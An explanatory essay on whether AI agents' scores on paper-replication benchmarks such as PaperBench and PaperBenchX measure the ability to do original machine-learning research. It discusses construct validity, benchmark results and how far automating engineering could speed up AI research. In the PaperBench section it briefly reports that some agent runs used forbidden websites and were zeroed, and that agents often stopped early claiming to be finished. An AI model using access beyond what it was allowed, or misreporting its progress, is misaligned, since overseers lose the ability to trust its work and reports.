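# Whether reproducing published machine-learning results measures the ability to do original research

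## What a replication task supplies and what original research demands

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data. Its results appear mostly in papers that propose a method and compare it with older ones in experiments. Researchers have recently begun to test AI agents (language models that can write files, run commands and work through many steps) by giving them a published paper and asking them to rebuild its experiments. OpenAI released one such test, PaperBench, in 2025. Forecasters are interested in the scores because an AI that could do AI research might speed up the development of its successors.

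Replication here means rebuilding a paper's experiments from its text, without the authors' code, and obtaining its results. Original research means choosing a question, finding an answer nobody has published, and showing that the answer is correct and matters. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) sorts tests called "replication" by how much of the original work the agent receives. Some supply a finished reproduction and require only a verdict on it. Others supply the authors' code to run, or a program with key pieces missing. The most demanding supply only the paper.

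### The parts of a project

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. In practice, researchers repeat these activities many times. The eight researchers interviewed in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result.

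In a hypothetical project, two researchers choose, from several possible questions, how to train image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, with less computation. Training passes through the same collection of pictures many times, and each pass is called an epoch. One researcher suspects that the program learns little more from pictures it already gets right, and proposes dropping any picture it has labeled correctly three epochs in a row. Coming up with a hypothesis or method to try is called ideation. Next they plan the experiments: which pictures, program and rival methods to use, and what to measure. They write the code, run it, and find that accuracy falls by nine points. After two days of debugging, they discover that a reversed condition had been discarding the hard pictures and keeping the easy ones. They fix it, run everything again, interpret the results, abandon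 a second idea that never worked, and decide that what remains is worth publishing.

Execution is turning a stated idea into working code, experiments and recorded results, including debugging. Research taste is judgment about which questions, ideas and experiments deserve the effort, and about when to stop or change course. The two researchers needed taste at nearly every step, including when they chose to spend two days hunting for a bug.

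Their paper reports 76.3 percent accuracy for ordinary training, 76.1 percent for the new method with 40 percent less computation, and 72.8 percent when they dropped the same number of pictures at random. Someone who sets out to replicate it faces these decisions:

| Part of the project | What the paper settles | What the replicator must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether training can skip some pictures | Nothing |
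| Ideation | Drop a picture after three correct epochs | Nothing |
| Planning experiments | The pictures, the program, the random-dropping comparison, accuracy as the measure | How many repeat runs to make; when the random comparison drops its pictures |
| Writing code | The rule in outline | Whether a dropped picture can return; whether "correct" refers to the original picture or to the cropped copies used in training |
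| Debugging | The figures to aim at | Where the fault lies |
| Running | The size of the original experiment | How to fit it onto the available hardware |
| Interpreting | The conclusion | Whether a one-point shortfall is failure or chance |
| Deciding what to do next | Which experiments belong in the study | Which missing detail to try next |
| Judging whether it matters | The authors thought so | Nothing |

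A paper's underspecification is the gap between what it states and what someone must decide in order to rebuild the work. These open decisions can cause errors that are hard to trace. For example, programs usually learn in large adjustments at first and smaller ones later, on a schedule that may count either individual steps or epochs, which are passes through the training data. If epochs get shorter as pictures drop out, a schedule that counts epochs produces fewer large adjustments than one that counts steps. A replicator who picks the wrong schedule may lose two points of accuracy and find nothing in the paper to explain it.

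### A target that someone has already reached

A published paper also gives its replicator a less visible advantage, the knowledge that the result can be achieved. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, a study of physicists repeating one another's measurements, Collins (2001) quotes one of them on the helium–neon laser, which takes so much patience to align that a newcomer would never believe it could work: "Once you know it will go you can do it."

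Collins argues that the more confident experimenters are in someone else's result, the longer they will keep trying to reproduce it. In his main case, physicists in Moscow had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals keep ringing for an extraordinarily long time, and Western laboratories could not get near their figures. A Glasgow team spent three weeks on one crystal and tried 20 ways of hanging it, without success. The Moscow physicists then checked their notebooks and reported that this crystal was worse than they had said. The Glasgow team still carried on, because working alongside the Moscow physicists had convinced them of the result, and they reproduced it in June 1999. The inventors of the picture-dropping rule had no earlier result to give them a similar reason to persist when their accuracy fell by nine points.

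A replication task comes with some assurance that the idea works, because ideas that failed rarely become papers. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a field that publishes almost exclusively positive results, typically a new method beating the previous best. The assurance is imperfect. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* covers a project that tried to reproduce published AI studies and succeeded, at least partly, with half of them. The rate was 86 percent when authors had shared both code and data, and 33 percent when they had shared only data. An agent working without the original code is closer to the 33 percent case, though a failed attempt does not show whether the original result was wrong or the description was too thin.

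Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* argues that a problem counts as a puzzle only if it is sure to have a solution. A jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes can't test a person's skill, since it may have no solution. A replication task is a good puzzle by this standard. But Kuhn also thought that most ordinary science consists of puzzles, whose outcomes scientists often anticipate in detail. Much original research therefore comes with a weaker assurance, from accepted theory, that an answer exists, although nobody has reported finding it.

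The other advantage is that the replicator knows what result counts as success. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* summarizes Collins's account of a dispute in which nobody knew this. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that a large aluminum bar in his laboratory was detecting about seven bursts of gravitational waves a day. Six other experiments found none. Physicists needed to know the right answer to tell whether a detector worked, but they had built the detectors to find that answer. Collins called this circular problem the experimenters' regress.

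A replicator can usually attribute a poor result to the implementation rather than the idea. If the picture-dropping code reaches only 67 percent, the paper's 76.1 percent points to a bug or a badly guessed detail. For the inventors, the same 67 percent would have been just as consistent with a bad idea. One researcher Owen interviewed described the same problem with delegating work to agents. When an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher cannot tell whether to give up on the method or blame the agent. Another said the worst debugging is the kind where the results are wrong but no error message appears. Test designers can withhold some of the published results. Falck and colleagues black out the figure that the agent has to rebuild, but the rest of the paper still conveys roughly what the figure should show.

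### The case against replication scores, and the case for them

People who discount replication scores argue that the hard part of research is search, which means choosing the right method before anyone knows it is right. The alternatives to a published method include some that researchers tried and dropped, and many more that nobody thought worth trying. A replication task gives the agent the successful method, so however well the agent codes, its score doesn't directly measure how well it would have chosen. Chan and colleagues similarly complain that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out generating and ranking ideas.

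Some evidence suggests that agents are weak at the decisions that are already made for them when they replicate a paper. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 152 papers chosen for talks at a leading conference and measured how closely an agent's decisions matched those of the human authors, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's best idea for each paper scored 0.29 on average when it was given the earlier literature and a general direction. Its experiment plans scored 0.36 when it was given the authors' idea, and its write-ups scored 0.65 when it was also given the findings. Its best ideas fully matched 42 percent of the checklist items about the research problem but only 12 percent of those about the method. These figures call for some caution because the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that the team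 picked because its training data predated the papers. The scale also measures resemblance, so an excellent idea that differs from the authors' counts as a miss.

Defenders of replication point to the details that papers leave out. Falck and colleagues write that a paper "lossily compresses the research that led to a discovery", so whoever reproduces it has to recover what is missing. This involves guessing at a detail, devising a run that would expose a wrong guess, and using the result to guess again, as researchers do in open-ended work. Collins explains that some gaps always remain because authors lack space, do not realize that readers need a detail, or do something important without noticing it. Defenders add that implementation and debugging take up most of a researcher's working time, and that many scientists learn their trade by repeating other people's results. Falck and colleagues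 concede that rebuilding a figure does not seem very creative, but argue that the skills used to fill in vague details may be the same ones that would let an agent design its own experiments.

Both camps can agree on who decides what in a replication, but they disagree about whether guessing a missing training schedule takes the same ability as proposing to drop pictures in the first place. A replicator guessing the schedule has a few plausible options and a published number to check them against, while the person proposing the method has neither. This is a reason to doubt that the two abilities are the same, but it does not settle whether replication measures research ability, because distinct abilities can still be correlated.

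### Four claims and the evidence each would need

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing four claims: that replication skill is part of research skill, that it is necessary for it, that it is sufficient for it, and that it merely predicts it. Psychologists have long had a way to distinguish such claims. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discussed tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as proneness to anxiety and "ability to plan experiments". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It becomes an issue when no single outcome can serve as the standard, which is surely true of original research, since citations, prizes and reviewers' opinions each capture only part of it. Cronbach and Meehl proposed specifying a "nomological network", a set of laws connecting the ability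 to other abilities and to observable things, and then checking whether test scores behave as the network predicts.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied the idea to AI. Their 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4 percent presented any evidence of construct validity. They distinguish the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and metric used to measure it. In a replication benchmark, the task is to rebuild a paper, and the metric is usually a replication score, the weighted share of the paper's listed requirements that an attempt meets. The phenomenon could be anything from coding to research ability, and the disagreement is mostly about which it is. Bean and colleagues advise measuring the components of a composite ability separately, which for research would mean separate scores for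 ideation, planning and execution. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) compares Cronbach and Meehl's account with later rivals and concludes that theirs best suits research on language models.

Few people would deny that replication skill is part of research skill. The evidence for this is what Cronbach and Meehl call content validity, which requires defining the full range of tasks that make up an activity and showing that the test samples them systematically. Replication tasks test execution extensively but don't test the choice of questions, so they support claims about only part of research skill.

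A test can predict job performance without resembling the job. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may still predict something the employer does care about. Replication scores could likewise predict research success, even if the critics are right about everything the task leaves out. The evidence would be a correlation, across many agents, between replication scores and the quality of original work. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) warns that benchmark scores may move together only because larger models with more training data do better at everything. A correlation among models of similar size and training would therefore be stronger evidence than one that spans several generations.

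Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough bounds on what a test measures. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, and 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which by definition is unrelated to creativity. Then at least 0.60², or 36 percent, of the test's reliable variation reflects creativity, and at most 1 − 0.40², or 84 percent. For replication, the irrelevant factor to measure would be contamination, meaning that the paper, its code or its method appeared in the model's training data.

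If original research requires replication skill, an agent that cannot replicate papers cannot do original research. A single good researcher who is hopeless at replication would refute this claim, while a thorough search that found no such researchers would support it. Interpreting a low replication score also requires looking at how the agent failed. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people take a test, because a low mark in mathematics means something different if the errors come from misreading the questions. Similarly, an agent that fails a replication because it ran out of time may still have the skill.

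Anyone who treats a high replication score as proof that an agent can do research assumes that being able to replicate is sufficient for doing research. An agent that reliably rebuilds papers but proposes nothing worth testing when it has to find its own question would refute that assumption. Supporting it would require trials in which nobody supplies the question, the idea or the target number. Training offers a further check, which Cronbach and Meehl take from work on coaching schoolchildren. The test measures something real if coaching improves schoolwork as well as test scores, and is a poor measure if only the scores rise. The equivalent for agents is to train them on replication and see whether their original research improves too.

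## PaperBench and the claim that replication indicates research ability

OpenAI built PaperBench to measure how well agents can replicate machine-learning research from a written description. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers selected as talks or spotlights at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The team worked with an author of each paper to divide its replication into requirements that a grader can mark as met or unmet, 8,316 in all. The agent has to produce code with one script that runs everything. It never sees the requirements, and it may not look at the authors' code. The team searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites and gave a zero to the 10 runs out of 646 that had used them.

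The agent receives the paper and an addendum of clarifications from its authors. This weakens the defenders' argument from missing details, because the authors have already answered some of the questions that a replicator would otherwise have to investigate. The PaperBench team also excluded papers with too little detail to replicate, as well as any that needed several linked machines, human annotators or closed models such as GPT-4. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce social science results and traced the failures partly to the agents' errors and partly to gaps in the papers. Because an addendum fills some gaps of this kind, a PaperBench score depends more on coding and running experiments, and less on guessing missing details, than a score for working from the paper alone would.

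### What earns credit

PaperBench has three types of requirement. One of the 20 papers is about predicting which questions a language model will start to get wrong after someone corrects its mistakes on other questions. For this paper, a code development requirement is met if the source code contains a correct procedure for collecting the model's answers and marking them. An execution requirement is met if the prediction method, with one component removed, ran on every combination of model and data in the paper and its scores were recorded. A result match requirement is met if removing that component lowered the scores, as in the paper.

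The full list contains 3,674 code development requirements, 4,076 execution requirements and only 566 result matches. The counts exaggerate the role of execution, because one paper on neural networks that solve physics equations accounts for 1,815 of the execution requirements. The final score weights requirements by importance and averages over papers, so no single paper dominates it. Starace and colleagues note that they could have listed only result matches, but they added the other two types so that agents would get partial credit and scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

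Together the requirements cover writing code, running experiments and obtaining results. Debugging earns no credit directly, though it helps with all three. An agent gets no credit for choosing the question, devising the method or designing the comparisons, because the paper already contains them. It does have to plan a little, since it must work out from the paper what to rebuild. Because the requirements are weighted by importance, it will also do better if it starts with the main experiments.

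The agent also earns no credit for interpretation. A language model judge compares the outputs with the paper, so the agent never has to explain what its results mean. If a correct rerun contradicted the paper, the agent would lose credit for that result, even though finding the contradiction would be useful research.

### The step from replication to open-ended research

PaperBench's impact statement claims more than the scoring system can support by itself. In it, Starace and colleagues write that replicating research from scratch indicates autonomy and expertise in machine learning, and they infer that a high-scoring model would have a "non-trivial capacity" for open-ended research on real problems. They also suggest using the benchmark within the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are more cautious in the abstract, which presents PaperBench as a way to understand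 agents' "AI engineering capabilities", and in the conclusion, which concedes that the benchmark "does not capture every aspect of real-world research".

Whether the claim is right depends heavily on what "non-trivial" means. Suppose an agent had joined the two researchers who had the picture-dropping idea, written their code, run their comparisons and found the reversed condition that delayed them by two days. It would have made a non-trivial contribution to open-ended research without having an idea of its own. In that sense, the claim is close to true by definition, because execution is part of research.

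PaperBench contains no evidence that an agent with a high score could also find its own research question and method. None of the agents attempted an original project, and none scored highly enough to test the inference. The paper's impact statement describes the ability to "refine and improve" published techniques as a step beyond replicating them, and it links faster and riskier progress to that step rather than to replication itself.

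The reference to autonomy is more persuasive. Each PaperBench task takes a human expert at least several days, and an agent that finishes one must work for a long time without help, recover from its own errors and decide how to use limited time. Original research requires all of this too, so an agent that gives up after an hour is unlikely to get far with either.

Other benchmark designers have made narrower claims. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test built from astrophysics papers, is based on the belief that faithful replication is "likely predictive of agent reliability during real research workflows". This claim concerns whether a researcher could depend on the agent's work, which doesn't require the agent to be creative. *NatureBench* (2026) places PaperBench among tests in which agents reproduce known findings. In its own tasks, agents independently solve a paper's scientific problem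 and try to match or beat the published result.

### The 2025 results

In the main comparison, Starace and colleagues gave each agent up to 12 hours per paper. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 21.0 percent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 percent, and the four other models scored 6 percent or less. Every model except Claude often stopped early, saying that it had finished or had run into a problem it could not solve.

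The team then removed the agents' option to stop and told them to work one step at a time. This raised o1 to 24.4 percent and lowered Claude to 16.1 percent, reversing their order. A good part of the difference between models therefore came from how they responded to instructions, so the scores are not a direct measure of skill.

For a human comparison, PaperBench recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 percent for o1. The comparison somewhat favors the humans because the o1 figure is an average over repeated runs rather than the best of three, and the participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use assistants such as ChatGPT.

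At first o1 scored higher than the humans, but its score hardly moved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. In a separate result covering all 20 papers, raising o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 added less than two points to its score.

The scores for each type of requirement help to explain why, although the human figures come from only three papers:

| Share of available credit earned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 papers) | o1, unable to stop early (20 papers) | Best human attempts (3 papers) |
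|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 35.4% | 43.3% | 72.4% |
| Execution | 1.8% | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Result match | 0.7% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Overall | 21.0% | 24.4% | 41.4% |

More than 18 of Claude's 21 points came from code that the judge read but did not see working. If replication means obtaining a paper's results, the 2025 agents replicated almost nothing, and even the PhDs earned less than a tenth of the credit for results. The judge was also least reliable on code development, which supplied most of the points. Compared with human graders, it scored 0.72 out of 1 on code development and 0.94 on result matches, using a measure that penalizes both false passes and false failures. Random guessing would have scored about 0.45 on either.

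Trained researchers beat the agent on PaperBench, as they should if it measures research ability, but this is weak support for the impact statement. The team did not recruit a comparison group of good software engineers with no research training, so it is unclear whether the PhDs did better because they were researchers or because they were competent and persistent programmers.

### Writing code and getting it to work

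Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour PaperBench attempt by o1 cost $400, plus $66 for grading, so they released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it. If execution were a single skill, the code-only score should predict the full score well. For o1 the correlation was only 0.48, so the two scores shared less than a quarter of their variance (0.48² ≈ 0.23). The correlation is weaker than it looks, because the full score includes the same code requirements, and this overlap alone should raise it.

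A separate skill of running experiments explains at most part of the mismatch. The correlation comes from one model, which scored so low on execution and results that its full score was mostly a code score too. Some of the mismatch probably reflects differences in how each paper's requirements are weighted, and some is luck. On one paper in the main comparison, three runs of o1 scored 45, 23 and 10 percent.

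The steep drop from code to results in the table is better evidence that writing code and getting results take different skills, but part of the drop would appear even if both took the same skill. Suppose a result depends on five pieces of code, each with an independent 72 percent chance of being right. All five will be right only 19 percent of the time. Someone who wants the result must therefore write far more accurate code or be good at finding the faulty piece.

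The 2025 agents seem to have done very little of the searching. Their submitted scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes out of an allowed 12 hours, which suggests that most never ran the experiments at close to full scale. Starace and colleagues concluded that the models were good at writing a lot of code but poor at integrating, testing and running it. A test of whether an agent can carry out a stated idea must therefore require the code to run and produce the results. A code-only score leaves out much of the work that the human participants did between the second hour and the forty-eighth.

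### Replication scores in late 2026

The models in the 2025 comparison are long out of date. Testing newer ones on the same 20 papers would risk contamination, since the original code for almost all of the papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent to have affected the models they tested, but warned that later models might have absorbed the solutions in training.

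Newer tests give a better idea of current ability, though their scores are not interchangeable. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can run code supplied by a paper's authors. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats it as saturated because agents have become so good at this that the test no longer separates strong agents from one another. Rebuilding a paper from its text still separates them. In August 2026, Falck and colleagues reported that an agent they had trained on replication outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks held back from its training.

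The lowest reported figure comes from PaperBenchX, which the company UniPat AI released in October 2026. The strongest model on it, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced only 13.98 percent of the papers. 允中 (2026) contrasted this result with an OpenAI model's solution, in 88 hours, of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The contrast looks awkward for anyone who thinks that replication comes before discovery, because the supposedly easier ability appears to be the missing one.

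*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sets 93 tasks, and hardly any of them involve machine learning, which makes the contrast much less strange. Seventy concern optics or radio-frequency devices such as antennas, and 17 come from chemistry, materials science and biology. Only the remaining six, about robots and simulated agents, come close to the papers in PaperBench. Agents have to work in specialist simulation software, where a badly chosen setting can produce believable numbers for the wrong physical system. A low score on PaperBenchX is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could replicate a machine-learning paper.

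The 13.98 percent also measures something different from PaperBench's 21.0 percent. It is the share of tasks, 13 out of 93, on which GPT-6 Astra earned more than 90 percent of the available credit. An agent that earned 89 percent on every task would score zero. The average credit per task, which is calculated in the same way as PaperBench's figure, was 59.08 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing 21.0 with 13.98 therefore doesn't show that agents have got worse at replication since 2025. The strict figure is still informative, because a reproduction with a serious error may be of little use. On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents earned more than 90 percent.

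### Where current agents lose credit

Wu and colleagues also divide their requirements into three groups: modeling (setting up the system and its parameters), execution (running the simulation properly) and validation (analyzing the output and checking whether it supports the paper's claim). GPT-6 Astra earned 72.7 percent of the credit for modeling, 69.4 percent for execution and 52.8 percent for validation. In 2025, agents on PaperBench earned credit for writing code but almost none for running it. The categories and fields differ too much for an exact comparison, but running the experiment no longer looks like the main obstacle. Of the 304 attempts that earned at least 80 percent for both modeling and execution, only 53 passed the 90 percent mark overall.

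One task asked for a simulation of eight small antennas inside a smartphone. GPT-6 Astra ran the required simulations and met several secondary criteria, but missed the main one, how well the antennas accept the signal fed to them. It had recorded a critical length from the paper as a parameter but didn't use it in the simulated design. 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, compares this to copying a dimension correctly from a blueprint and then failing to build to it. On a related task, according to the same article, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left a square out of a formula and changed the direction of a component without repeating the full run afterwards. It scored zero for validation.

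Careful researchers catch mistakes like these by asking whether a result makes sense before they build on it. The same habit matters in original research, so PaperBenchX tests something a discoverer needs, even though it supplies the question and the method. PaperBenchX presents replication mainly as a condition of trust, arguing that before anyone relies on AI for new science, "it should be able to reproduce what science already knows". This argument allows that an agent could discover something without being able to give others good reason to believe it.

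The comparison with mathematics is a poor test of that possibility. 黄 reports that the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released that week came from an internal model, so the successes and failures may belong to different systems. The figure of 722 is also a count of what the model produced, whereas 13.98 percent is a success rate on a fixed list of tasks. A human mathematician who had never simulated an antenna would show the same pattern. To show that an agent can have one of the two abilities without the other, someone would have to test the same agent on replication and original work in the same field.

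允中 offers a more useful explanation: mathematics has Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, but there is no equivalent checker for a simulated antenna. A mathematical agent can propose many arguments and use Lean to reject the bad ones. An agent working on antennas has to notice for itself when a plausible number came from the wrong design. Machine learning is closer to antenna design in this respect, because a faulty experiment can run without an error message.

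## How researchers spend their time, and what followed when AI took over engineering

The strongest reason to take replication scores seriously is that, according to their defenders, researchers spend most of their working time writing and debugging code. If the defenders are right, a high score is some evidence of how much of research AI could take over, even if the agent never has an original idea.

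### What fills the working day

The evidence comes mainly from interviews. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) is the full report on eight interviews for the research organization Epoch AI. Every participant described engineering and debugging as important and slow. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are vital, though their accounts suggest that these take little time. One said that a bad choice of topic can spoil all the work that follows.

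Owen also asked them about two tests for AI agents that were then in development. In one, the agent had to replace a component of a language model with sparse attention, a published alternative that needs less computation, then retrain the model and measure its performance. In the other, it had to find a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight predicted that agents able to do such work would automate a significant part of AI research, and some of their descriptions implied that this part took up half of researchers' working hours. One participant, who estimated 60 percent of their own time, had spent most of a month implementing and testing published versions of sparse attention. That work was close to replication and was part of a research project.

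The other two thought their work depended on harder and more open-ended tasks. One of them estimated that the sparse attention test represented "hours or days in a multi-month project", and doubted that research could gain much from automated coding. This participant argued that when nobody has done something before, good research requires "writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make", and keeping track of those decisions for when something goes wrong. In the picture-dropping project, for example, researchers who received finished code from an agent might not know that it involved a decision about whether a dropped picture could return, which they would remember making if they had written the code themselves.

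This objection is a better argument against delegating engineering than against testing it. If people come to understand a problem by writing the code, then implementation includes some of the thinking that critics of replication attribute only to coming up with ideas, and an agent that reproduces a paper has to do some of that thinking too. But the objection also implies that researchers who delegate the coding may lose some of the time they save, because they later have to work out what the code does.

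Engineering also covers more than replication tests do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that people carry out at leading AI companies, modeled on a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its purpose is partly to help interpret benchmarks: when a score rises, the list shows which parts of the job the improvement covers. The tasks fall into six categories, and a replication test covers them very unevenly:

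| Category | What it includes | What rebuilding a paper tests |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | How to divide limited time |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Engineering plans |
| Build | Code and datasets | Most of it, especially code |
| Run | Training runs, hardware, serving models to users | Experiments on modest hardware |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, other people's work | Understanding one paper and comparing results with it |
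| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Very little |

The "Run" category includes keeping large clusters of machines working. PaperBench excluded papers that needed several linked machines. One researcher Owen interviewed said that dealing with problems in large clusters took up much of their work and rarely appeared in papers. Replication therefore probably covers a smaller share of the engineering at a leading AI company than at a university.

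Epoch AI also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, but the list makes it harder to mistake progress on one task for progress on the whole job.

Later interviews suggest that researchers still see engineering and coming up with ideas as separate challenges for AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI to master programming first and then become capable of research. One company researcher thought that a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D". If that is right, replication is a good measure of nearly all the abilities that matter for research.

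Fifteen of the 25 participants, however, distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two participants said the difficulty was validation, because AI can produce plenty of ideas but has to tell the good ones from the bad. A replication test doesn't require that judgment. The interviews record informed opinion and are not a representative survey of the field, since most of the 182 researchers the team invited did not take part.

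### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest as it was. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *f* for the unchanged part and *f*/*s* for the part that AI does, so the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If the picture-dropping project took 50 days, 40 of them spent on engineering and debugging, then *f* = 0.8. Agents that did this work ten times faster would cut the 40 days to 4 and the whole project to 14, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if agents did the engineering instantly, the other 10 days would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 5.

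The formula assumes that agents' work needs no checking, that nobody waits for computers, and that researchers do the same work as before in the same proportions. The first two assumptions make it too optimistic. All four of the participants who discussed reliability with Owen pointed out that people would have to inspect an unreliable agent's work, which might cancel the benefit. Suppose the two researchers spend 10 days checking the agents' code, a quarter of the time they would have needed to write it. Suppose too that their experiments need 20 days of computer time, during which they can do nothing else useful:

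| Situation | Days without AI | Days with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering is ten times faster | 50 | 14 | 3.6 |
| The researchers also check the code | 50 | 24 | 2.1 |
| Experiments take 20 days to run, without checking | 70 | 34 | 2.1 |
| Checking and running time together | 70 | 44 | 1.6 |

Computing power may set the tighter limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much mental labor. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI progress would be only about 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments already had to wait for computers,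 so extra labor would not produce an enormous speed-up.

Better judgment could still get more research out of the same hardware. The researchers Forethought interviewed mentioned avoiding subtle bugs, stopping unpromising experiments early and testing ideas at a smaller scale. Their estimates of the benefit varied widely. One thought that eliminating bugs would speed up experiments by 5 percent, while two others estimated a factor of 2 to 5. Small experiments stand to gain the most, because coding them usually takes longer than running them, but they cannot always replace large ones, since some techniques work only at large scale.

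The formula can be too pessimistic because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. When engineering takes less time, they may run more experiments for each idea, such as testing another dataset, repeating a doubtful result, or trying a variant they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, compares several economic models of this choice. If code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, his calculation reduces to the formula above. If researchers can make some use of extra code, they gain more. In a standard intermediate case, they divide their time as before, get *s* times as much engineering done, and multiply their output by *s* to the power *f*. With *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, this gives 6.3, which is above the limit of 5 that applies when researchers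 only do the same projects sooner.

Kwa has some evidence that the mix of work does change. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half of their time and the proportions of work were fixed, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. If the extra code is as good as the old, researcher output in the intermediate case rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

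Much of the new code may be worth less than the old. AI often uses more lines to do the same job, and people ask it for things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa says that at METR these have included a diagram of all the dependencies between tasks in a project. After accounting for such problems, his central estimate is a gain of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

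If researchers get 2.5 times as much done, AI progress speeds up by less than 2.5 times, because experiments still need computers. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, a form similar to one used in forecasting models. If compute stays the same, the 3.6-fold speed-up from the original example makes progress about twice as fast (3.6^0.55 ≈ 2.0). The exponents are estimates, but the gain will shrink in a similar way under any rule in which labor and compute both matter.

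### Why hours are a poor guide to importance

Because planning is quick, the formula gives it little weight. In the 50-day project, AI that did all the non-engineering work instantly and just as well would save 10 days, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. But the researchers' choices affect whether the other 40 days produce anything useful.

Suppose that each project takes 50 days and one in five succeeds, so a useful result takes 250 days of work. AI that helped the researchers choose better projects, and raised their success rate to two in five, would reduce this to 125 days without shortening any project. AI that chose instantly but badly might shorten each project to 40 days, but if only one in ten succeeded, a useful result would take 400 days. Automating the tenth or fifth of the working day spent choosing projects could therefore double a team's output or cut it by more than a third. One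 of Owen's participants said more generally that automation might have a much larger or smaller effect than one would expect from the number of hours involved.

Fast engineering can make up for some bad choices of what to test. At 14 days per project, the researchers could test almost 18 ideas in the 250 days that used to cover five. If the extra ideas were as good as the first five and there were enough computers to test them all, results would come 3.6 times as fast, even with no improvement in taste. Fast engineering helps less when each test is expensive or when the results are too ambiguous to show which ideas were good.

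A replication test that samples the tasks that take up 80 percent of researchers' working hours therefore does not measure 80 percent of their ability. It is better evidence about research acceleration, which is how much faster research advances because AI does part of the work. Forecasting that acceleration also requires knowing what limits the rest of the work.

### The 2024 forecast after two years

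Owen's participants all expected automation over the following five years to be concentrated in implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than in forming hypotheses or analyzing results. They disagreed about how far it would go, and only two expected that by then agents would write the code and run the experiments from researchers' plain-language descriptions.

Something close to that arrived in about two. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labor. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. These figures measure running time, and an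 agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

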